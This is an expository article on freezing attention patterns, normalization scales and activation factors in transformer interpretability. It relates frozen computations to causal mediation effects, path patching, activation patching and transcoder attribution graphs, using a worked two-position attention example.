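# Freezing nonlinear components in interpretability: what it does to causal claims

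## The nonlinear parts of a transformer and what freezing them means

Interpretability researchers use freezing to simplify the analysis of how a trained neural network arrives at its output. They run the network on one input, record some of the quantities it computes, and treat those quantities as constants while analysing everything else. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, they usually freeze the weights that attention uses to mix information from different words, the numbers that normalization layers use to rescale their inputs, and the factors in the feed-forward layers that let a signal through or shut it off. With these held constant, the remaining computation is linear, so its output is a sum in which each word or internal component has a definite share.

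Researchers freeze the nonlinear parts of a transformer because linear systems are easy to decompose. But the frozen quantities aren't really constants, since they change with the input. How much this matters depends on the question and on which quantity is frozen.

### The parts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token that could come next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) based their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this additive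 structure, and most later work on freezing starts from it.

Attention layers carry information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the stream by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by a constant. For each query, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides the results by their sum. This gives positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and a final matrix maps the result back into the stream.

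Elhage and colleagues' central observation was that these steps fall into two separable halves. The query and key matrices together determine where a head attends (the QK circuit). The value and output matrices determine what it copies from there and what effect the copy has (the OV circuit). In symbols, the output at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

where x_j is the stream at position j and A is the attention pattern. The OV half is linear in the stream. All the nonlinearity sits in A.

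The split causes errors even in tiny models. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit can make "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit can make an attended "keep" raise the odds of "mind" and "bay". But the OV circuit raises the odds of both words whichever word attends to "keep". Elhage and colleagues point out that the head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they found such errors often in one-layer models.

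A very small head will serve as the running example here. It has two positions, and the stream at each is a single number: x at the first, 0 at the second. Let the query equal 1, and let the key and the value both equal the number at the position. The scores are then (x, 0) and the values are (x, 0) as well. Softmax over (x, 0) gives the first position a weight of e^x / (e^x + 1), which is the logistic function σ(x). The second position contributes nothing, so the output is

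y = x · σ(x)

At x = 2 the weight is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. The input x is used twice, once to determine the weight and once as the value the weight multiplies.

Most current designs put a normalization layer before each attention and feed-forward layer to control the size of the vector it reads from the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply learned constants. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the division is the only nonlinear part. The number the layer divides by is the normalization scale. It depends on the entire vector, so any component that writes to the stream slightly changes how strongly the next layer receives every other component's output.

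The feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. A basic MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies an activation function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. ReLU, the simplest activation function, leaves positive numbers alone and sets negative ones to zero. GELU and SiLU are smoother versions. SiLU, also called Swish, has the formula x·σ(x), which is the output of the two-position head. Many recent models instead use a gated MLP, which computes two different linear functions of the stream, applies an activation function to one, and multiplies the result by the other.

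### A factor times a signal

All of these nonlinear parts fit one template:

y = s(x) · x

Here x is a signal and s(x) is a factor that depends on the input. Fixing s at its value on one particular input leaves a linear map.

| Part | Factor to freeze | Signal that stays variable |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | attention pattern A | the values |
| LayerNorm | 1 / standard deviation | x minus its mean |
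| RMSNorm | 1 / root mean square | x |
| ReLU | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | x |
| SiLU | σ(x) | x |
| GELU | Φ(x), the normal distribution function | x |
| Gated MLP (SwiGLU) | Swish(Wx) | Zx |

Researchers assembled this set of frozen components over several years. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues froze only attention patterns. They set normalization aside because they held that it merges into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but that variable scaling is the normalization scale itself. They also held that GELU prevented the same treatment of MLPs. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) also froze the normalization scale. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) and *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) went on to split activation functions into factor and signal as well.

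The last row of the table involves a choice that the template doesn't show. A SwiGLU unit computes Wx · σ(Wx) · Zx, where W and Z are learned matrices, so the input appears in three places. Freezing σ alone doesn't make the unit linear, because it leaves the product of Wx and Zx, which quadruples when the input doubles. Golden freezes all of Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let both sides of the multiplication vary and halve the gradient through it. The architecture doesn't determine which treatment is correct, and the two assign different credit to the components that contribute to Wx.

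Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, split the MLP at yet another point. They describe both attention and MLPs as selection weights multiplied by values. The selection weights are the attention pattern in attention and the activated neurons in an MLP, where the values are rows of the second weight matrix. Because those rows are fixed parameters, freezing the MLP's selection weights would remove all dependence on the input. They therefore trace back through the selection weights, dividing each neuron's credit among the components that fed it in proportion to what each supplied. Apart from a safeguard against near-zero denominators, this is arithmetically the same as freezing the ratio of a neuron's output to its input, which for GELU is Φ(x), as in the table. For attention, their method differs from plain freezing because it also sends credit back through queries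 and keys.

### Two operations with one name

Researchers use "freezing" for two different procedures.

One kind of freezing changes the forward pass, the computation from input to output. The researcher runs the model once and stores certain quantities, then runs it again with something altered, inserting the stored values wherever the model would recompute them. This is an intervention, and it produces an output that the unmodified model would not have produced. In the running example, the weight stored at x = 2 is 0.881. When x is then set to 1, the frozen head returns 0.881, while the real head recomputes its weight and returns 0.731.

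Elhage and colleagues introduced "freezing attention patterns" as a thought experiment in which a second run reuses the attention patterns recorded in the first. They observed that in the second run the logits of a one-layer attention-only model are a linear function of the tokens. They also forced recorded patterns through a series of runs, limiting how many heads in succession a signal could pass through, and found that a two-layer model gained little from one head copying what another had already copied. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) uses freezing to follow a single attention head's contribution through a gated MLP. It stores the RMSNorm scales, the gate activations and the other inputs to the multiplication from the normal run, and reuses them for each head in turn. Because of the gate, the contributions found this way add up only approximately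 to the MLP's true output.

A researcher can freeze whole components as well as factors. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before producing the noun that follows. They amplified or deleted internal features representing the upcoming word, such as "accountant", and in one version of the test held all the model's other features at their original values. Freezing the other features shrank the effects considerably, which showed that the upcoming word influences the article partly through them.

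The other procedure leaves the forward pass alone. Neural-network software computes derivatives in a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant during that pass, which changes the derivative but not the model's output. In PyTorch the instruction is a call to `.detach()`. Ali and colleagues showed that the procedure needs only one such call on the attention pattern in every head and one on the denominator in every LayerNorm, with the rest of the gradient code unchanged. The procedure determines how a researcher divides up an output that the model has already produced, and it involves no experiment on the model.

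Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze components in both the backward and forward passes. They replace MLPs with transcoders, sparse substitutes made of more interpretable units called features, and compute the strength of each connection between features with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. They then test the connections by perturbing features in the original model while holding attention patterns at their unperturbed values. Using stop-gradients in the backward pass has become common practice. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to ReLUs, attention patterns and normalization factors, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applies them to normalization terms, attention computations and MLP nonlinearities.

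One word covers both procedures because the derivative under a stop-gradient is exactly the slope of the forward-frozen model. If every nonlinear factor is held constant, the forward-frozen model is linear apart from a constant offset, so multiplying that slope by an input change of any size gives exactly the change in output that a frozen forward run would give. If some nonlinear factors still vary with the input, the match holds only for small changes.

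A frozen forward run and a stop-gradient calculation give the same numbers, but the first shows what a modified model does, while the second shows how an output divides up under a certain convention. Using either one to predict what the unmodified model would do requires a further inference.

### The missing term

How far the frozen slope lies from the true one follows from the product rule of calculus. If y = s(x)·x, then

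dy/dx = s(x) + x · s′(x)

The full gradient is s(x) + x·s′(x). The frozen gradient keeps s(x) and drops x·s′(x), the term that comes from the factor's response to the input. In the running example, s is σ, whose derivative is σ(1 − σ). At x = 2 this derivative is 0.105, so the omitted term is 0.210. The frozen slope is 0.881 and the full slope is 1.091.

The same rule applies to a full-sized attention head, though there is more to keep track of. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) calls the two terms the value path and the weight path. The value path is the attention weight times the value matrix. The weight path runs back through the softmax to the scores, then splits into a query branch and a key branch. Freezing the attention pattern deletes the whole weight path, so a position that affects a head only by supplying the query gets no credit from that head. Ali and colleagues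 note that the query side "appears disconnected" under their rule.

The size of the omitted term depends on the component. For ReLU it is zero, because the factor is constant on each side of the switching point, so the frozen and full gradients are equal. Golden therefore makes no change to ReLU networks. Forward freezing still affects a ReLU, since a unit frozen "on" stays on when its input turns negative. For normalization, the omitted term can be as large as the frozen derivative. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, because the root mean square doubles too. The true derivative in that direction is therefore zero, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The frozen derivative is not zero, so the omitted term must cancel it.

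A small omitted term also doesn't prove that the factor was unimportant. At x = 10, the example head gives its first position a weight of 0.99995, and the omitted term is only about 0.0005. The softmax has saturated, so a small change in the score barely changes the weight. Elhage and colleagues warned that when a head attends to a position very strongly, the gradient on its key is tiny, and a gradient-based method will give little credit to the token that caused the head to attend there. Keeping the weight path in the derivative does not fix this problem.

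Although the full gradient is the true slope, one reason to prefer the frozen slope is that it accounts for the whole output. Multiplying the frozen slope by the input gives the output, 0.881 × 2 = 1.762. The full slope gives 1.091 × 2 = 2.182, which has no particular meaning. Golden checked this property on complete language models, including members of the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. With the nonlinear factors detached, multiplying the derivative with respect to the token vectors by those vectors reproduced the model's final output vector with a relative error of around one part in a million at standard precision. The ordinary derivative did not reproduce it.

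Exact reconstruction at the original input follows from algebra once every part has the form s(x)·x and no constants are added along the way, so the test confirms that the stop-gradients are in the right places in the code. It is not evidence about what the model would do with a different input, and Golden says explicitly that the match holds only at the input where the derivative was taken.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) states the distinction in general terms. Methods that freeze parts of the model divide up the logit itself. Plain gradient methods don't make that simplification, but they explain the logit's sensitivity to slight perturbations. In the running example, the logit to be divided up is 1.762 and the sensitivity is 1.091, and a question about one can't be answered with the other.

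### Predictions away from the original input

Interpretability researchers rarely stop at dividing up an output. They want to know what would happen if a component were weaker, absent or reversed. The running example is simple enough to compare both approximations with the truth. Start at x = 2 and move x elsewhere:

| x moved from 2 to | True output | Frozen prediction | Full-gradient prediction |
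|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no change) | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.671 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.420 |
| −2 | −0.238 | −1.762 | −2.602 |

On a graph, the full-gradient prediction is the tangent to the curve at x = 2, and the frozen prediction is the straight line from the origin through the same point. Both give the correct value at x = 2, but only the tangent has the correct slope. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. The comparison is a fair description of how the error grows, but a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, and a model with frozen attention generally doesn't.

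The tangent given by the full gradient is therefore much more accurate for small changes. When x moves from 2 to 1.9, the tangent is off by 0.0003 and the frozen line by 0.021. At x = 1 the tangent is still closer, with an error of 0.060 against 0.150. Below about x = 0.63 the frozen line is closer. At x = 0, which is equivalent to removing the signal, the frozen line is exactly right, while the tangent overshoots to a negative number.

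Freezing is exact here partly because of how the example is built. When x is zero, both positions have a value of zero, so the attention weights don't affect the output. If the second position has a value of 1 instead, the original output is 1.881. When x is then removed, the real head splits its attention evenly between the two positions and returns 0.5, while the frozen head keeps the second position at its old weight and returns 0.119. Freezing is no longer exact for removal because attention that leaves one position has to go to another. The full gradient is even less accurate, with an estimate of −0.091.

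Both methods fail when x changes sign. Ameisen and colleagues routinely make this kind of change in real models, testing a feature by setting it to the negative of its original value. In the example, the true output at x = −2 is −0.238, but the frozen line predicts −1.762 and the tangent predicts −2.602. The predictions are wrong because both methods start from a point where the attention weight is 0.881, while at x = −2 the weight is 0.119 and the head has almost stopped attending to the first position.

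## Which causal question a frozen computation answers

When x moves from 2 to 1 in the running example, the real head returns 0.731 and the frozen head returns 0.881. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different causal effects. Statisticians distinguish such effects with causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for finding how much of a cause's influence passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here, x is the cause, the attention weight is the mediator, and y is the outcome.

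### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), first presented in 2001, set out definitions that interpretability researchers have since adopted. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The drug is the cause, aspirin the mediator and recovery the outcome.

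An ordinary trial measures the total effect by letting treated patients take as much aspirin as they like along with the drug. The investigator finds the controlled direct effect by giving everyone the same dose of aspirin, and would find the natural direct effect by keeping each patient at the amount they took before treatment. The natural indirect effect is the change in recovery if patients don't get the drug but take the aspirin they would have taken with it.

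One of the two direct effects can be zero when the other is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero because this patient took no aspirin before treatment, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not zero.

In symbols, let Y(x, m) be the outcome when the cause has the value x and the mediator has the value m. Let M(x) be the value that the mediator takes on its own when the cause is x, and let the cause move from x* to x. Each effect then matches an operation on a network:

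| Effect | Definition | Operation on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Make the change and recompute everything after it |
| Controlled direct | Y(x, m) − Y(x*, m) | Make the change with the mediator held at a chosen value m throughout |
| Natural direct | Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Make the change with the mediator frozen at its value in the original run |
| Natural indirect | Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*)) | Keep the original input and give the mediator its value from the altered run |

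Activation patching appears twice in this table because the effect it measures depends on what the researcher takes as the cause. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the prompt as the cause and the patched component as the mediator, so a patching score is a natural indirect effect. If the component itself is the cause, the same score is a total effect, because the model recomputes everything after the component.

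Pearl's last definition, the path-specific effect, covers cases where holding a variable fixed can't isolate the path of interest. Suppose X affects Z, Z affects both W and Y, and W affects Y. Isolating the path X → Z → W → Y requires giving W's function the new value of Z and Y's function the old one. Pearl therefore fixes the inputs to particular functions and lets the variables themselves vary.

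A forward run with frozen attention patterns measures a natural direct effect, with the patterns as mediators. The effect is direct only relative to those mediators. In a deep model, a signal can still travel through the values of many heads in succession, so the result is more exactly a path-specific effect, covering every route that avoids queries and keys. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the normalization denominators in their attribution graphs, which leaves fewer routes. The number for a route describes what happens when the frozen quantities can't respond, so it is an error to read it as a total effect, which includes their responses.

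This section uses Pearl's names for these effects, but names vary in the literature. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect to Robins and Greenland, who called it the "pure" direct effect in 1992. Pearl kept their definition but renamed it "natural". Some authors still call Pearl's natural indirect effect "pure" and use "natural" for a different indirect effect.

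### Splitting one change between two paths

The example head is small enough to run with every combination of value and weight:

| | Weight from x = 2 (0.881) | Weight from x = 1 (0.731) |
|---|---|---|
| Value 2 | 1.762 | 1.462 |
| Value 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 |

Going down the left column changes only the value path, and the output changes by −0.881. This is the natural direct effect, which a frozen run measures. Going across the top row changes only the weight path, and the output changes by −0.300, the natural indirect effect. The two effects add up to −1.181, but the total effect, from the top left corner to the bottom right, is −1.031.

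The missing +0.150 is the interaction between the paths. It equals the change in the value times the change in the weight, −1 × −0.150. It is positive because a drop in the weight reduces their product less once the value has halved.

Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect of a change minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change takes the weight from 0.731 back to 0.881 while the value stays at 1, which adds 0.150, so the total effect is −0.881 − 0.150 = −1.031. In a linear model, the reverse change has exactly the opposite effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Frozen explanations rely on this sum even though the head isn't linear.

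One could restore additivity by assigning the interaction to one path or dividing it between them. If the value changes first, the value path gets −0.881 and the weight path gets −0.150. If the weight changes first, the shares are −0.731 and −0.300, respectively. Dividing the interaction equally gives −0.806 and −0.225. Each pair adds up to −1.031. Every split is consistent with all four runs in the table, and no other runs are possible, so no experiment on the head could show that one split is right.

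The problem isn't specific to small numbers or to attention. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein affects the disease alone. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, and all of the drug's benefit comes from its interaction with the protein. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that researchers shouldn't treat this interaction term as a nuisance, since it can carry clinical information of its own.

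The difficulty disappears for very small changes, because the interaction is a product of two changes and shrinks much faster than either. In the limit, the product rule splits the derivative into one term for the value path and one for the weight path, with no interaction left over. The split is therefore unambiguous for a derivative but not for a finite change, such as removing a component.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved a general version of this for transformers. They treat a single component as the mediator and the rest of the residual stream as the route around it. The interaction is then the change in the component times the change in the rest of the stream, weighted by the average curvature of the downstream computation. It is zero if that computation is linear over the range in question, or if either change is zero.

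The fraction of an effect removed by freezing can lie between 0 and 1 even when there is a large interaction. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) measures mediation by perturbing some input features, freezing one layer at its unperturbed activations and recording what fraction of the total effect disappears. It also counts how often this fraction falls outside the range from 0 to 1. This never happened, and the paper concludes that the additive split held exactly. But the example head would pass this check too. Freezing the weight removes 0.150 of a total effect of 1.031, or about 15%, while changing the weight alone has an effect twice as large as the amount removed.

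The number of ways to define an indirect effect grows with the number of mediators. For just two mediators, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* lists eight versions of the indirect effect through a given route, which differ in the values assigned to everything off the route. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which could be treated as a mediator. In the two-mediator case, the parts add up to the total effect only for particular combinations of versions. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes an alternative from the statistical literature, which keeps a separate residual term for the interactions among mediators.

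### How path patching isolates a route

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to measure path-specific effects in GPT-2 small. They studied indirect object identification, in which a sentence introduces two people and then repeats one of the names. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name, which averaged 3.56. For every sentence they made an altered version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and neither of the original names was a better answer than the other.

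To measure how one head (the sender) affects the query of a later head (the receiver), they ran the model four times:

1. They ran it on the altered sentence and stored all the activations.
2. They ran it on the original sentence and stored all the activations.
3. They ran the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the altered sentence and freezing the output of every other head at its original value. The model recomputed its MLPs and layer normalizations. They saved the query that the receiver would have computed from the resulting stream.
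4. They ran the original sentence a last time with the saved query inserted into the receiver, and let the model recompute everything after it.

The drop in the score in the last run measures the route's importance. The same procedure works for a key or a value. The researcher saves and inserts that quantity and leaves the receiver's other two inputs unchanged.

The third run freezes the other heads, so the sender's change can't reach the receiver through them. It can still get there through MLPs, so "direct" here means unmediated by attention. Attribution graphs use a different frozen set. Wang and colleagues freeze the whole output of each intermediate head, which blocks changes through the values as well as the attention pattern, but they let normalization scales adjust. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention pattern and the scales but leave the values free.

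In the fourth run, the receiver's attention pattern is not frozen. The algorithm in the paper's appendix overwrites only the receiver's chosen input and computes every other node from the current run. A new query therefore produces new attention scores, a new pattern and a new output, which then affects all later heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their starting point is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream:

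G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path from input to output, and they give each appearance its own copy of x. To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, they put a different input into the copy inside f₁(f₀(·)) and keep the original input in the other three. This means computing f₀ twice, once on each input. If the final output stays the same, the path doesn't matter for that pair of inputs. They show that the result equals a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

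An attention head reads the stream separately for its query, key and value, so this copying gives each of the three its own set of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used these separate paths to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying whatever followed it. In the standard account, the value depends only on the token to be copied, the query only on the current token, and the key only on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. The researchers scored the account on a scale where 100% means the patched model matches the original's loss on every token, and 0% means the account does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant.

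The claim about the value scored 64.1%, the claim about the query 48.7% and the claim about the key 53.3%. All three together scored 28.2%. Adding further paths, including ones that let a head attend to words likely to recur whatever came before them, raised the combined score to 73.5%.

These tests also required unfrozen attention patterns. If the patterns had been frozen, changing a query or key could not have affected the output, so any claim that a path into the queries or keys is unimportant would have scored 100%, even if it was false.

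### Heads that redirect other heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver, which measures each head's direct effect on the logits with all the other heads frozen. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out. These heads attend to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output, so the team called them Name Mover Heads.

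They then found four earlier heads, in layers 7 and 8, that influence the Name Movers' queries. When they patched the routes from all four heads to these queries at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first mention of the repeated name and less to the correct name. In a normal run, therefore, the four heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues called them S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

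A further experiment replaced the outputs of the four heads with their outputs on sentences in which the roles of the two names were reversed, then recomputed the rest of the model. The score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The Name Movers now attended to the wrong name and copied it. Most of the signal from the four heads concerns position, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases it as "Don't attend to the name in first/second position".

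Freezing the Name Movers' attention patterns would have hidden this mechanism, because the measured effect through their queries would have been exactly zero for every sender. By comparison, freezing in the worked example lost only 0.150 out of 1.031.

An analysis with frozen attention patterns would still capture other parts of the same circuit, because freezing the patterns preserves routes through values. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition Heads get their information mainly through their values, from heads that detect the repeated name. Some of those detecting heads are induction heads, which depend on earlier heads through their keys, and the analysis would miss that link too. It would therefore show real connections with gaps between them.

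### Which value to freeze at

So far the frozen value has come from the original run. It could also come from the altered run or from an average over many prompts, and each choice answers a different question. In the example head, moving x from 2 to 1 changes the output by −0.881 with the weight held at its original value of 0.881, by −0.731 with the weight held at its altered-run value of 0.731, and by −0.5 with the weight held at 0.5, which is even attention to both positions.

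The last of these is a controlled direct effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives VanderWeele's formula for calculating the total effect from it. For the example head, the formula starts with the controlled direct effect of −0.5 and adds −0.381 because the original weight was 0.881, not 0.5. This gives the natural direct effect of −0.881. Adding the indirect effect of −0.300 and the interaction of +0.150 gives a total effect of −1.031.

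The choice matters just as much when the researcher patches whole components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Putting a component's altered activation into the original run tests whether its original activation was necessary for the behaviour, while putting the original activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that the scores from these two tests differ by exactly the interaction term.

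They then scored every attention head both ways on several tasks and models, and compared the rankings. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the altered sentence swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On a task about comparing years, it fell to 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching in one direction could therefore give a quite different list of important heads from patching in the other.

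For example, inserting the original output of head 9 in layer 9, one of the Name Movers, into an altered run raises the score by 2.575, more than for any other head. Replacing its output in an original run lowers the score by only 0.294, which ranks it twelfth. The heads that detect repeated names show the reverse pattern. They have a large effect in the original run and almost none in the altered one, where no name is repeated and later heads have nothing to act on.

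Even the sign of an effect can depend on the frozen value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the 144 heads into the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit and the 118 outside it. Patching the outside heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was at its original values, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was at its altered values. Whether the outside heads help the model therefore depends on which values the circuit has.

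The causal question also depends on what replaces the original input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", with a number in place of N. The model normally assigns an 88.1% probability to another number coming next. When they added random noise to the input of head 6 in layer 5, the probability fell to 82.5%. When they gave that head a different number as input, the probability was 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps detect that the previous token is a number, without tracking which number. On this reading, the head helps explain why the model predicts a number, but not why it predicts a particular one. Adding noise tests for the first effect, and substituting a different number tests for the second.

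Averages have the same problem. Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of heads outside their circuit with means, because setting them to zero gave noisy results. They took the means from the sentences with three unrelated names. Every original sentence repeats a name, so means taken from those sentences would have preserved that information, and the heads that detect the repetition would have seemed unnecessary.

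Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and found that the scores varied widely between sentences from the same distribution. The circuits derived from such scores, often with faster approximations, also changed with the sample of prompts, the type of replacement and other settings. They argue that a component's importance score is a random variable, not a fixed property. Freezing at the original run at least makes the choice of run explicit, but the result then applies only to that run.

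### When a direct effect is the right target

A direct effect is still a legitimate quantity, and Pearl gives several cases in which people need it. A contraceptive pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause thrombosis. The total effect varies with how likely the women in a study were to become pregnant, but the direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship that carries over to other populations. In a discrimination case, a court asks whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's sex had been different and everything else the same. A manufacturer that plans to eliminate its drug's headache side effect needs to know whether the drug will still work once patients no longer take extra aspirin for the headaches, which is a question about the natural direct effect.

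Interpretability has questions of this kind too. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads write the answer to the output, rather than help another head write it. Total effects can't separate the two, because changing an S-Inhibition Head also changes what the Name Movers write, so freezing the other heads was the right way to find the Name Movers. Similarly, asking what information a head copied, given where it attended, is a question about the value path with the attention pattern held fixed.

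People who use explanations usually want to know what the intact model would do. If an engineer suppresses a feature to stop some behaviour, the attention patterns will change in response. Pearl treats the corresponding medical question, how much good the drug does given people's existing aspirin habits, as a question about the total effect. The manufacturer's question was about a direct effect because the manufacturer could produce a drug that didn't cause the headache. But nobody deploys a model with attention patterns frozen from one recorded prompt, because the model has to compute its own patterns on each new prompt.

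The argument from stability also applies only in part. The OV circuit stays the same across prompts, but a frozen explanation multiplies it by the attention pattern of a particular prompt, which is not stable. In the example head, the direct effect per unit of x is the attention weight, which is 0.881 at x = 2 and 0.731 at x = 1. Pearl notes that in nonlinear systems the direct effect depends on the level at which the investigator holds the mediator, so the investigator should choose that level to match the policy under study.

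For a specific change to a specific prompt, a researcher can check whether the direct effect is a usable estimate of the total effect by running the model with the patterns frozen and again with them free. The difference between the two results, −0.150 in the example, is the part of the total effect that the frozen explanation leaves out. The researcher can't determine from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the weight path and how much from the interaction.

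## The case for freezing: transcoder attribution graphs

The main argument for freezing attention patterns is that it splits the hard question of why a model produced a word into two easier ones: what the model computed from the text, given where its heads attended, and why the heads attended there. With the patterns fixed, answering the first question takes a largely linear calculation that researchers can work out exactly. Ameisen and colleagues defend their attribution graphs in these terms. Their graphs account for the information that moves from one token to another, but not for why it moves.

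### Origins of the method

The division goes back to Elhage and colleagues, who used it to analyse small models that had attention layers but no MLPs. With attention patterns fixed, every layer of such a model is linear and the model is a product of its layers. Multiplying out the product gives a sum with one term for every route from an input token to the output, a step they call path expansion. For a one-layer model, the logits at position i are

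logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j

Here t_j identifies the token at position j, W_E turns it into a vector, W_U turns the final stream into logits, and W_OV^h combines the value and output matrices of head h. The first term is the current token's direct effect on the prediction, and each other term is one token's effect through one head. A two-layer model adds terms for pairs of heads, where a later head copies an earlier head's output. Such a pair acts like a single head whose attention pattern and OV matrix are the products of the two originals.

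Elhage and colleagues also expanded the attention scores, splitting each into contributions from pairs of components, one on the query side and one on the key side. They used this to work out why induction heads attend where they do, so they answered both halves of the question for these tiny models.

They had much less success with MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

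Two papers in 2024 extended linear analysis to MLPs by replacing them with transcoders. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) credited the idea of investigating transcoders to a conversation with Joshua Batson, who later became the corresponding author of *Circuit Tracing*. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) inserted transcoders and a related tool, sparse autoencoders, into GPT-2 small. They reported that the computation through OV circuits and MLPs became strictly linear, so they could calculate each node's effect without a linear approximation.

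In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They say the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as Dunefsky and colleagues'. Their additions include a transcoder that spans layers, explicit nodes for the transcoder's errors, and a pruning method that considers the whole graph.

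### How a transcoder replaces an MLP

A transcoder takes the vector that an MLP reads and predicts the vector that the MLP writes. Its hidden layer is very wide, but only a few of the units in it are active on any one token:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector x is the MLP's input, ŷ is the transcoder's prediction of the MLP's true output y, and f sets negative or small values to zero. Each unit of z is a feature, with an encoder vector that determines what it responds to and a decoder vector that it adds to ŷ in proportion to its activation. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ and y while limiting how many features are active, either with a penalty or by keeping only the k largest activations. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and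 the output tokens it promotes.

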